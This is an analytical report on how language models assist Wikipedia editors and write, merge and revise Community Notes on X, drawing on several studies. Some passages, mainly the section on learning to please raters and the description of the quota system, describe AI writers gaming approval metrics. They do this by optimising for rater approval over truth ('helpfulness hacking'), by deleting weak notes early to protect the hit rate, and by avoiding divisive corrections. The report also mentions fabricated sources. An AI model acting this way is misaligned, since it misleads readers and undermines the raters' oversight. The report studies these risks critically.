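A model can also look for mistakes by checking Wikipedia articles against each other. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIRE, a system that takes a fact from one article and searches the rest of Wikipedia for contradictions. It can run further searches to tell apart people with the same name or to explain technical terms. It then scores how likely a contradiction is and shows the evidence to an editor.

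CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of those as real contradictions. The team estimated from this that at least 3.3% of facts on the English Wikipedia conflict with another, give or take 1.7 percentage points. Many of the contradictions they studied were mundane. In a separate collection of 331, 23% involved numbers that differed by one.

WikiCollide is a dataset of 955 facts that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent. On its test portion, CLAIRE was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 59% for calling every fact consistent. The models behind CLAIRE are now old, and newer ones may do better.

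CLAIRE was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced editors each spent half an hour searching one article for contradictions with CLAIRE, and half an hour searching another with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more with CLAIRE. The study was small, and the team had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain in everyday editing could well be smaller.

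Some of CLAIRE's errors would matter a great deal in a dispute. It sometimes treated different people's beliefs as a contradiction, as if "Alice believes Earth is flat" conflicted with "Bob believes Earth is round". It also flagged legitimate disagreements between scholars. NPOV often requires an article to report these differences, so an editor who removed them as inconsistencies would make the article worse.

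Even a real contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong. One Wikipedia table dated the title of Duke of Châtellerault to the year its recipient was born, 23 years too early. Someone has to consult the original sources to correct such an error, and Bayer (2025), in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, noted that nobody had yet done so.

### Rating news outlets

Reliability is harder to test because no document contains the right answer. Researchers therefore usually compare models' ratings with those of professional raters. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the homepages of 2,302 news outlets and compared the models' ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

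The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini rejected a third of them. A homepage may not show how an outlet corrects its mistakes, which NewsGuard considers. The models also did well on outlets that another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, placed at either extreme, but they disagreed about those with medium credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash called about half unreliable. Editors are most likely to argue about outlets in this middle group, so high agreement at the extremes doesn't help them much.

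All three models were also more likely to reject a reliable outlet if it leaned right. This would be a serious problem in an arbiter, because its mistakes would keep hurting the same side.

Agreement with raters is a limited test of how well a model judges sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news brands, treats Media Bias/Fact Check as one professional standard but notes that it is contested and centred on the English-speaking world. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), people also disagreed with each other: non-experts trusted about 95% of mainstream news outlets, while journalists judged 30% of them not credible.

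Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources they have repeatedly discussed, and software can apply such judgments without making its own. *Citation Watchlist* (Harej and Ocaasi, 2024) describes a tool that marks edits that add links to questionable sites. A bot can also flag papers that journals have retracted. Someone still has to decide what to do with the sentences that relied on those papers, and this can take years. Bayer describes a study of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted papers, in which problematic citations stayed up for a median of 3.68 years.

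Some research suggests that models do better when people choose the evidence for them. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims and concluded that models need curated material even when they can reason and search the web. Curation may improve their accuracy, but it leaves the hardest part of a sourcing dispute to the people who choose the material.

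Choosing which sources to treat as reliable can be highly political. DiResta reports in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger wants it to treat *The Epoch Times* as reliable. Deciding how much weight to give each side is no easier to automate. A model could collect every article on the congestion charge and count how many take each side, but ten newspapers repeating one press release shouldn't count as ten independent sources.

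### Jimmy Wales asks ChatGPT for a review

In July 2025 Jimmy Wales suggested on his Wikipedia talk page that a language model could help with creating articles. 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* reports that he had tried ChatGPT on a draft and thought its feedback could be useful. Editors replied that the feedback was full of mistakes.

The AI feedback confused basic Wikipedia policies, including verifiability and notability (whether a subject deserves an article). It suggested citing a source that was not in the draft and, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025), recommended sources that did not exist. It also recommended Harvard Business School press releases, which cannot establish notability because they are not independent.

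Wales still had a reasonable complaint. In his account, which the forum commenter brucethemoose reposted, reviewers had rejected the draft several years earlier. Somebody then improved and resubmitted it, and received the same template message. Wales could not tell what was wrong with the draft and said the reply "might as well be 'Computer says no'", although a person had sent it. He asked ChatGPT because the human review gave the writer so little guidance.

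A better model, given the draft and the relevant policies, would probably avoid most of the errors that editors found. The rule on press releases is written down, and software can check whether a source exists. This would remove much of the objection to using a model for advice that a writer is free to ignore. The feedback would only have to be more useful than a form letter, and it could point to the exact sentences that need an independent source.

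Better models would not settle who decides which sources count as reliable. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Verifiability on Wikipedia* examines how Basque, Korean and German editors understand reliability in contexts where different sources are available. A model could learn what each community has decided and apply it consistently. But if it also ruled on new cases, it would be making policy, and editors who disagreed would need some way to overrule it.

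Wales told AFP, in *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, that newer models fabricate less, but that Wikipedia would not let them edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough". More accurate models could eventually resolve that concern, but editors would still have good reason to keep deciding which sources to trust, since they have to defend the article when somebody challenges it.

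## Writing corrections that people then vote on

On Wikipedia, a model advises an editor about sources, and the editor decides what to do with the advice. Models do more on Community Notes, where an AI note writer is an automated account that finds a misleading post, researches it and proposes a note under its own name. Human contributors rate the note as they would anyone else's, so the account cannot publish it on its own.

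### Why people keep the vote

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that people and models submit notes to a single pool and that only people rate them. Three of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X. Their main argument is that readers trust a note because of who evaluated it, regardless of who drafted it. Someone who distrusts both X and its models might still accept a note that people from opposing camps approved.

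They also think people and models are good at different parts of the work. A model can pick out fast-spreading posts, search many sources and draft notes for far more posts than volunteers could cover. People do better with breaking news, niche subjects, and posts whose meaning depends on how readers will take them, and they can write notes on topics that the models overlook.

Li and colleagues also propose using the ratings to train the models. One model would learn to predict how different kinds of rater respond to a draft. Software would combine these predictions into an expected note intercept, the bridging algorithm's score. Training would then reward the writing model for drafts with high expected scores.

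Models can write notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. Li and colleagues suggest grouping near-identical notes so that people rate only a few of them, and reusing approved notes on similar posts. X relies mainly on limiting how many notes each AI writer can submit.

### Entry checks and quotas

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the AI Note Writer interface as of June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work for SpaceXAI and run both the interface and its largest user, so their paper is an insider account of how the system works rather than an independent evaluation.

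Members of the public can run an AI writer from an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and is not already a Community Notes contributor. X limits each note to 280 characters and requires a link to a source. Raters see each note labeled as AI-written.

A new AI writer must pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes before any go to raters. At least 95% of the notes must have links that load, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on past ratings to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding an opinion.

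ClaimOpinion is easy to pass. At least 30% of the new writer's notes must score above the lowest fifth of existing Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the lowest twentieth. By definition, 80% of existing Helpful notes score above the first threshold and 5% score below the second. Of the 52 accounts that submitted the required 50 notes, 47 passed. The link check is also weak because it does not test whether the linked page supports the note.

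After entry, a writer's quota depends mostly on its hit rate.

hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) ÷ (Helpful + Not Helpful + Needs More Ratings)

Suppose 18 of a writer's last 100 notes were rated Helpful, 3 were rated Not Helpful and 79 still need more ratings. Its hit rate is (18 − 3) ÷ 100, or 15%, so it can write up to 200 notes a day. This daily limit rises steeply with the hit rate.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
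|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The interface calculates the hit rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for correcting posts that few people see. A writer also cannot submit more than five times its recent daily average of notes in a day. If raters reject at least eight of its last ten decided notes, its limit drops to two notes a day.

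These standards are demanding compared with human performance. Miller and colleagues report that among human-written notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4%, at which an established AI writer would be allowed only about five notes a day.

The formula gives writers a good reason not to waste raters' time. But an accurate note that divides the camps counts the same as a pointless note that nobody much likes, since both add to the denominator but not the numerator. An operator who wants a larger quota therefore has a reason to avoid subjects on which the camps disagree about the facts.

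AI writers also have fewer posts to choose from than people do. They pick from four feeds of posts that X users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether a post is true. The smallest feed has about 428 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The largest has about 24,389, and one question to Grok can be enough to put a post there. Writers need a good record to use the larger feeds, where posts arrive sooner. The median post is about three hours old in the largest feed and ten hours in the smallest.

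### How the Community Writer works

The biggest user of the public interface is the Community Writer, SpaceXAI's own AI note writer. It has the same quotas as everyone else, and its code is open source.

Suppose it finds a post claiming that the congestion charge "cut traffic in half", with a photo of an empty street. In all but the smallest feed, a model first estimates how likely the post is to receive a Helpful note from anyone. The estimate is based on the post's text, its views and shares, the author's following, and how earlier notes on the author's posts fared, not on a check of whether traffic halved.

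This filter lets through only 17.1% of posts in the largest feed. It saves a lot of work, but it also drops some posts that people correct. The unfiltered feed contains 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote Helpful notes, and the filtered one contains 55.8%.

If the congestion charge post gets through, two versions of Grok research it separately. Both can search the web and X and look at images and video. One is Grok 4.20, a general model given detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, was trained further on what people found helpful in past notes. Either can decline to write if the post needs no correction or the sources provide too little evidence. Otherwise, each writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best one from each model.

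The drafts then go through several filters. The Helpfulness Rejector, another customized version of Grok, predicts whether raters will approve the note, and is more lenient when many users have requested a note. The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the writer's 100 latest Helpful notes and 100 that raters disliked to avoid repeating specific mistakes.

The Screenshot Rejector checks sources most directly. It receives screenshots of the post and of the full page behind every link in the draft. If the draft says that the photo of the empty street dates from a lockdown in 2020, the linked page must show the same photo in its original context. A draft that fails the first check gets three more and must pass all of them. This is a sensible way to catch real but irrelevant links. However, Miller and colleagues describe it as a filter for posts with images or video, so a note on a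 plain-text post about the charge would not get this check.

After submitting a note, the Community Writer checks its ratings every minute. A simple statistical model estimates the note's chance of success from how many raters on each side of the viewpoint axis liked it and what reasons raters gave. If the note seems unlikely to succeed, the Community Writer deletes it, usually after five or more ratings but sometimes after only three. The deleted note still counts towards the writer's total, but early deletion can prevent a Not Helpful verdict, which would lower the hit rate further. The writer can also propose a revised note one hour and three hours later, if the revision is different enough to be worth rating.

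The table shows how posts moved through this process over four weeks in June 2026. The Community Writer mostly skipped posts for which it had already proposed a note.

| Feed | Posts in the feed | Passed the post filter | Received a draft | Received a submitted note | Received a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
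| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

In the largest feed, the filters blocked the notes on almost nine in ten of the posts that had drafts. About one post in 720 received a Helpful note from the Community Writer. Even after this filtering, raters approved notes on only 8% to 11% of the posts where the Community Writer submitted one.

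### Half of the notes that people see

Between June 2 and June 29, 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes on X and 52% of those that reached Helpful status. It used only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because it deleted weak notes early. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the Community Writer's surviving note came first 60% of the time.

Among posts with Helpful notes, 42% had notes only from AI writers, 30% had notes only from people, and 28% had both. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI notes and found them good enough not to write their own. That is probably true of some posts, but on others nobody may have had the time or interest to write a note.

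They also report that the number of notes reaching Helpful status each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. AI writers very likely caused much of this increase. But a comparison over time cannot show how many of the posts that AI writers corrected would eventually have received notes from people anyway, or whether the AI notes discouraged some people from writing their own.

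The number of AI accounts overstates the number of independent writers. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and describes the people in charge as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) says that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer uses several accounts.

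### Are AI notes better received than human ones?

Two studies from outside the company compared AI notes with human ones, with opposite raw results. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) found that 18.0% of AI notes reached Helpful status, against 8.9% of human notes. It was written for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) found that 13.07% of AI notes reached that status, against 18.02% of human notes.

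Purnell used X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026, which included 31,464 notes from 24 active AI accounts and 392,451 from people. Of these, 71.5% of the AI notes and 79.5% of the human notes were undecided and still needed more ratings. The raw rates count every undecided note as a failure, although many had too few ratings for a decision. Purnell therefore also compared only the decided notes. Among those, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were Helpful.

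If undecided notes are left out, a writer whose notes often divide people could still look excellent on this measure, because some notes have plenty of ratings but remain undecided when the camps disagree. A writer could also improve its score by deleting notes that raters are about to reject.

Neither of Purnell's comparisons controls for which posts the notes were about. AI writers could write only about posts that users had already questioned, which tend to be widely seen, while people could write about any post, including obscure cryptocurrency scams. Also, 17.6% of human notes said the post was not misleading, while all the AI notes said it was.

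Li and Bakker compared AI-written and human-written notes on the same posts. Both had earlier helped to write the proposal with X's staff, but for this study they built their own AI writer. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and write one. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 contributors gave the notes 108,169 ratings.

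On these posts, 18% of human notes reached Helpful status, about twice the human average in Purnell's data from roughly the same period. This suggests that much of the AI writers' raw advantage in Purnell's study came from which posts they wrote about.

Li and Bakker's raw rates put the AI notes at a disadvantage, though. Among the 814 posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI one, because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag the post. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median AI note received 22. X's scoring penalizes large intercepts, so a note with few ratings tends to score lower even if it is just as well liked by the people who see it.

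One of their two corrections for this was to analyse each rating separately, so that a note was not penalised for having fewer ratings. Their model predicted each rating from whether AI wrote the note and where the rater stood on the viewpoint axis. It also accounted for differences in how generous raters were and for differences between individual notes. Among raters at the centre of the axis, AI notes scored 0.104 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1.

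When Li and Bakker divided raters into three groups, this advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Their analysis using a continuous political axis implies that raters far to the right preferred human notes. Under the bridging algorithm, a large advantage among neutral and left-leaning raters may not get many more notes published.

They also recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. A slightly higher share of AI notes reached Helpful status (2.40% compared with 1.89%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Both rates are low because the method discards most of the ratings. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the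 same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, the AI note won 15.8%, and the human note won 13.2%.

Using the same raters does not remove every difference, because the order in which they read the notes may affect their ratings, and the data do not show that order. Someone who has just read a good human note may find that an AI note adds nothing, or may understand the AI note better. Still, both corrections favour the AI notes, so people seem to have received them at least as well as human notes on the same posts. The margin is small, and the result applies to one writer using models from 2025.

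On posts with both AI and human notes, raters praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes (58.2% against 51.2%). When they criticized a note, they were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%) but more likely to call them unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%).

Purnell found the same weakness in the wider data. One AI note correctly explained the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. Another pointed out that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, although the post was about what people had discussed there. More careful research would not have helped with either note, because neither post needed correcting. Across Purnell's data, contributors rated AI notes unnecessary about 277,000 times.

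### Learning to please the raters

The most serious objection is that an AI writer may learn to write notes that raters approve of instead of true ones. Most of the Community Writer's parts predict or reward approval, including the post filter, CN Grok's extra training, ClaimOpinion, the Helpfulness Rejector and the deletion model. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and warn that models could become very good at writing persuasive notes that sound neutral but are wrong. More capable models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, making errors harder for raters to spot.

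A model could drift this way without anyone intending it. Suppose the Community Writer has two drafts about the congestion charge. One reads, "Traffic fell by 6%, according to the council." The other says that the council counted 6% fewer cars at twelve junctions and has no figure for the whole city. The shorter draft cites a real source and sounds moderate to both camps, but it wrongly implies that the figure covers the whole city. If few raters open the report, the shorter draft may well get better ratings, and training on those ratings would teach the model to leave out details like the twelve junctions. Purnell assumes that a rating takes a minute and a half, which isn't long enough to read much of a council report.

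Li and colleagues' basic safeguard is that people make the final decision. This doesn't answer the objection that the model learns what those people will approve. Their better reply is to help raters find errors. They suggest that one model attack a note and search for misused sources while another defends it, and that the rater judge the argument. A good critic would point out the twelve junctions. But they acknowledge that models that help raters could make the same mistakes as models that write notes.

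Miller and colleagues also stress that people's ratings decide which notes appear, and they cite evidence that approved notes are accurate. In a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but those notes date from before X allowed AI writers. Approval may be a weaker sign of accuracy now that software selects drafts for their predicted approval than it was when volunteers wrote the notes.

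The evidence on AI notes is more limited. In Li and Bakker's matched comparison, raters with criticisms marked 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human notes as incorrect, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Purnell's data, raters gave incorrectness as a reason in 31.9% of Not Helpful ratings on AI notes and 31.6% of those on human notes. Not Helpful ratings made up a slightly smaller share of the total for AI notes, so raters marked them incorrect in about 10% of all ratings, compared with 11% for human notes.

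Raters complain about errors in AI and human notes equally often, so these figures give no sign that AI notes are less accurate. They also suggest that AI notes are better received because of their tone and sourcing. But raters would not mark a note as incorrect if it fooled them. Li and Bakker also used a general model with no special training on ratings, so their results are weak evidence about CN Grok, which had such training.

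Li and Bakker also compared the sites that the notes cited, using credibility ratings from an outside service. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average was 1.66 for AI notes and 1.53 for human notes. The service covered only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human notes' links. In a more useful test, fact-checkers would examine a random sample of Helpful notes from the Community Writer and from people, without knowing who wrote which. X publishes its notes, so outside researchers could do this.

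Raters catch some bad AI notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one note that said a September 2025 incident happened after Donald Trump's presidency had ended, and another that called him a private citizen. Raters voted against both. But almost anyone could spot these errors, so catching them does not show that raters would notice a missing qualification about twelve junctions.

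Even an unapproved note can mislead people. In October 2025, an AI writer wrongly claimed that a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. X never showed the note publicly, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the false claim and later deleted the post. CJR reports that the AI writer eventually corrected itself.

Raters can also fail to approve notes that are correct. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) examines a rumour that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's feed had updated the other leading candidates' totals a minute before his, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals.

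DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the rumour. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes correctly said the rumour was false, including 13 written entirely by AI. None of the 60 reached Helpful status. Nearly all had enough ratings, but the camps did not agree on them.

One of X's collaborative notes, which a model drafts and contributors help revise, initially supported the rumour. It correctly stated that the screenshot matched what news sites had shown, but missed that the sites' figures were incomplete. Later versions corrected this. An AI writer trying to raise its hit rate would have done better to leave the posts alone than to submit an accurate note on this rumour.

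## Merging objections and rival notes into one text

An AI note writer adds one more note for raters to choose from. A model that merges several notes, or revises one in response to objections, has more power because it determines what raters vote on.

Suppose three contributors have written notes on the post about the congestion charge. One gives the council's figure of 6%, another says the council counted cars at only twelve junctions, and a third blames roadworks for the fall. Raters who think the twelve junctions matter most can vote for that note. If a model merges the three into 280 characters and leaves out the junctions, raters can only approve or reject the result, and most will never know that someone raised the point.

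Merging objections and rival notes into one text is close to the job of a Wikipedia closer. Li and colleagues argue that readers care about who evaluated a note rather than who drafted it. That argument is weaker for merged notes, because the model has already weighed the objections before anyone rates the text. Contributors can still write a rival note, but this limits the model's power only if someone actually writes one.

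### Supernotes

*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that merges several unpublished notes on a post into one. At the time, 91% of posts with proposed notes had no Helpful note. The team thought some good notes failed because they sounded one-sided, and others because each contained only part of the relevant information.

The paper's main example is a post saying that President Biden would cancel medical debt if he was re-elected. One note said that he lacked the authority, citing a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. A second said that he wasn't going to do it and that re-election would change nothing because he was already president. A third said that his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote combined the first and third notes, leaving out the second note's combative tone but also its sensible point about re-election.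 It kept the first note's inference from student loans to medical debt, which the system could not check because it did not read the linked pages.

To make a Supernote, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes for each post. It received the existing notes in varying selections and orders, along with their ratings and the raters' reasons. Filters then removed candidates that were argumentative or speculative, ran over 280 characters, or contained a link not in the original notes.

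A simulated jury scored the remaining candidates. The system picked raters at random from the Community Notes data and used a neural network to predict how each would rate the candidate. The team developed the network with 2.1 million past ratings. Its inputs were the post, the note, how generous the rater usually was, and where the rater stood on the viewpoint axis. The network gave a probability for each of the three possible ratings, and the system drew one rating at random using those probabilities.

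If every juror has a 60% chance of rating a note Helpful, always choosing the most likely rating makes the jury look unanimous. Drawing each rating at random according to these odds preserves that uncertainty, and it cut the average error in predicted note scores from 0.16 to 0.09.

The system then used the Community Notes scoring formula to combine the jurors' predicted ratings. It already had the jurors' intercepts and factors, so it only had to estimate those of each candidate note. This amounts to subtracting the overall mean and each juror's usual generosity from the predicted ratings, plotting what remains against the jurors' positions on the viewpoint axis, and drawing the best-fitting straight line. The line's slope is the note factor, and its height at the centre of the axis is the note intercept. The candidate with the highest intercept became the Supernote.

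On past posts with real ratings, the jury picked the highest-scoring note 70% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 49% on posts with more than three notes.

The team then recruited 42 people in the United States, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each saw 12 posts from a pool of 100, with the Supernote and the best existing note unlabeled and in random order. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave Supernotes an average rating of 0.76 and existing notes 0.58. In a second test, 20 people preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time, so the jury improved on merging alone.

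The choice of posts favoured Supernotes, though, because the team included a post only if its Supernote's jury score was above 0.40 and higher than that of the best existing note. When the team applied the scoring formula to the participants' ratings, Supernotes averaged 0.32, compared with 0.24 for existing notes, but this was below the usual threshold for Helpful status. Supernotes may have fallen short partly because each note had only about five ratings, which tends to lower its score.

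The test also could not show whether merging had lost anything important. Participants compared the Supernote with one existing note, so they would not have noticed if a good point from another note was missing. Nobody asked the people who wrote the original notes whether the Supernote represented them fairly.

### How collaborative notes work

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which a model drafts and then revises as contributors rate them and suggest changes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that the model is Grok.

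A draft begins when a "top writer" requests a note on a post. Top writers must have at least ten more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones and a lifetime hit rate of at least 4%. Miller and colleagues found that only 3.5% of the people writing notes in June 2026 qualified. The requirement for suggesting changes was lower. According to Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026), contributors needed a writing impact score of at least 2, based on how their own notes had fared.

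According to De and colleagues' 2026 study of the feature, the system next collects the post, its comments, any images or video, and existing notes. Grok assesses the post, checks sources and writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that are not in English, look like spam, have an unusual style or get a low accuracy estimate from a model. The system stops after ten failed attempts.

Contributors rate the draft like any other note and can add a suggestion in their own words. Before revising a note, the system assesses whether the story has changed, which suggestions to adopt, and whether the new text differs enough from the old. It rarely changes a Helpful note unless the note turns out to be inaccurate, but it readily replaces Not Helpful ones. Contributors learn whether the system adopted their suggestions and why.

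Suppose Ben suggests adding that the council counted cars at only twelve junctions. The model could add this, dismiss it as minor or decide that the note already covers it. Contributors vote only on the resulting wording, not on that decision.

### Which suggestions the model adopted

De and colleagues collected all the collaborative notes up to May 5, 2026. There were 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. They used GPT-5.5 to sort the suggestions by purpose. About 40% challenged a claim in the note, 21% were about Community Notes policy or whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context.

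The model adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticized a source and 31.3% of those that gave editorial advice, such as putting the sources on a new line. It adopted only 1.2% of value judgements and 4% of objections to the use of AI. It adopted specific suggestions with checkable details more often than vague ones, and nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing checkable.

These adoption figures also come from a model. Grok 4.20 compared each suggestion with the old and new versions of the note and answered yes, partially or no, using a prompt from X's own code with the instruction to answer no when in doubt. The figures therefore measure how often one Grok model judged that a revision by Grok reflected a suggestion. The team checked GPT-5.5's sorting of 100 suggestions against that of two people and found good agreement about the suggestions' purpose, but it describes no such check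 on the adoption figures.

The instruction to answer no when in doubt may have made the figures too low. But a model could count a suggestion as adopted when the revision had weakened it. If Ben asks for the note to mention the twelve junctions and the new version says "the council counted cars at selected sites", Ben would probably say it hadn't adopted his suggestion.

There is other evidence that models are poor judges of whether a combined text represents each contributor's view. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), people wrote down an opinion on a public issue and then rated a summary of many people's opinions, including how well it represented their own. General-purpose models rated the same material, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones, never above 0.4 (1 would be perfect). For a collaborative note, X could more easily get evidence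 by asking the person who made a suggestion whether the revision dealt with it.

### Did the notes improve?

Contributors rated the final versions of collaborative notes significantly more helpful than the first drafts. Notes with seven or more versions improved more than those with two or three, although scores often fell from one version to the next before rising again.

Some of this improvement might have happened without any useful suggestions. A Not Helpful verdict prompts a revision, so the revised notes probably include some that got unusually harsh raters the first time. Their scores would tend to rise with a new set of raters even if the text stayed the same. De and colleagues also report that each note's best version scored higher than its first draft, but the highest of several noisy scores is usually higher than the first one. X could measure the effect of revision properly by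 resubmitting some notes unchanged.

The team also looked at 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion and had scores from before and after. Revisions that adopted a challenge to a factual claim improved by 0.085 more than those that didn't, after controlling for the note's earlier score and the number of suggestions. That is a substantial difference, since a note usually needs a score of 0.40 to reach Helpful status. Adopting criticism of a source had no clear effect, though the model adopted such criticism most often.

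Revisions gained slightly less (a difference of 0.034) when they drew on a suggestion from a strongly partisan contributor, meaning one whose factor was above 0.5 or below −0.5. This could be because partisans push notes towards wording that the other camp dislikes. But divisive posts probably attract more partisans, and notes on those posts would do poorly whoever made the suggestions.

Raters' partisanship may matter because people who rate collaborative notes are more polarized than those who rate other notes. They are also more experienced, averaging 936 ratings each, compared with 252. Revisions with suggestions from more active raters improved slightly more, so excluding these raters to reduce partisanship could easily make the notes worse.

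When X launched the feature, its staff promised higher ratings, and Indicator quotes the engineering lead, Jay Baxter, also predicting "very fast, very accurate notes". But the collaborative notes that got a verdict took longer to reach it than other notes did. Nobody has yet compared the accuracy of collaborative notes and other notes, although revision corrected the note that initially supported the rumour about the Los Angeles election.

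### Why so few become Helpful

Collaborative notes reached Helpful status much less often than notes written by people or by AI writers alone.

| Type of note | Reached Helpful | Median number of raters | Average number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 | 25.7 |
| Written by people | 9.0% | 23 | 75.6 |
| Written by AI writers | 14.1% | 12 | 33.1 |

Counting every version separately would make collaborative notes look worse, because a note rated Helpful on its fourth version would also count as three failures. But posts had only 1.8 versions on average, so even if the 1.8% is a share of versions, Helpful collaborative notes could have appeared on at most slightly more than 3% of posts.

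A shortage of ratings probably explains much more. Miller and colleagues report that a note generally needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful, but at least half of collaborative notes had five or fewer raters across all their versions. Those notes had almost no chance of becoming Helpful, regardless of their quality.

This could even explain the whole gap with human notes. If so, collaborative notes with enough ratings would have to succeed at least 9% of the time. Since only 1.8% of all collaborative notes succeeded, at most a fifth could have had enough ratings, which is plausible with a median of five raters.

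It is less clear why so few people rated the collaborative notes. De and colleagues suggest that contributors may dislike working with AI or feel they should also write a suggestion. Dislike of AI can't be the whole reason, because raters can also see which notes come from AI writers, and those had a median of twelve raters. Some contributors may have seen a collaborative note, found it useless and moved on. If so, the low number of ratings partly reflects low quality.

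Many raters also don't come back after a revision. Of those who rated the first version of a revised note, only 40.9% rated the second and 21.7% rated the fifth. Each version counts as a new note, so if twelve people rate a draft and five of them return, the improved version needs at least five more raters to have a realistic chance. This makes it harder for revised notes to succeed, but it can't explain why first drafts fail.

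The team propose carrying ratings over from earlier versions, using people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else's opinion had changed. This would save a lot of effort, but it would also count people as supporting text they had never read. Someone might approve a note because it mentioned the twelve junctions, and the scorer could count that approval towards a version that left them out. It would be safer to notify earlier raters of a revision and show them what had changed, which would also make a second rating quicker.

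Collaborative notes may also deal with harder posts. On 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note, nobody had proposed any other kind. Perhaps other writers avoided these posts because the claims were hard to check or the camps were unlikely to agree. But some of the posts may have had few readers, which would explain the lack of both rival notes and ratings.

*Request a Note* (2025), a study of 98,685 posts on which X users had requested notes, found that contributors neglected the political content that requesters emphasized. This fits the idea that requests lead to harder posts, although only top writers can start a collaborative note. Collaborative notes did worse than other notes on every topic, including sport and music, so subject matter alone does not explain their low success rate.

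The Community Writer gives some indirect evidence. It succeeded on 5.7% of posts when revising notes that had not yet become Helpful, compared with 8% to 11% on its first attempts. This suggests that posts still needing a revision are harder than average, but the drop is much smaller than the gap between collaborative notes and other AI notes. AI writers also skip posts where they predict failure, while a collaborative note begins with a person's request.

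A fairer comparison would use the roughly 2,500 posts that had both a collaborative note and another kind, as Li and Bakker did for AI and human notes. Until someone does this, the 1.8% is good evidence that the process isn't getting many notes published, but weak evidence that the notes are bad.

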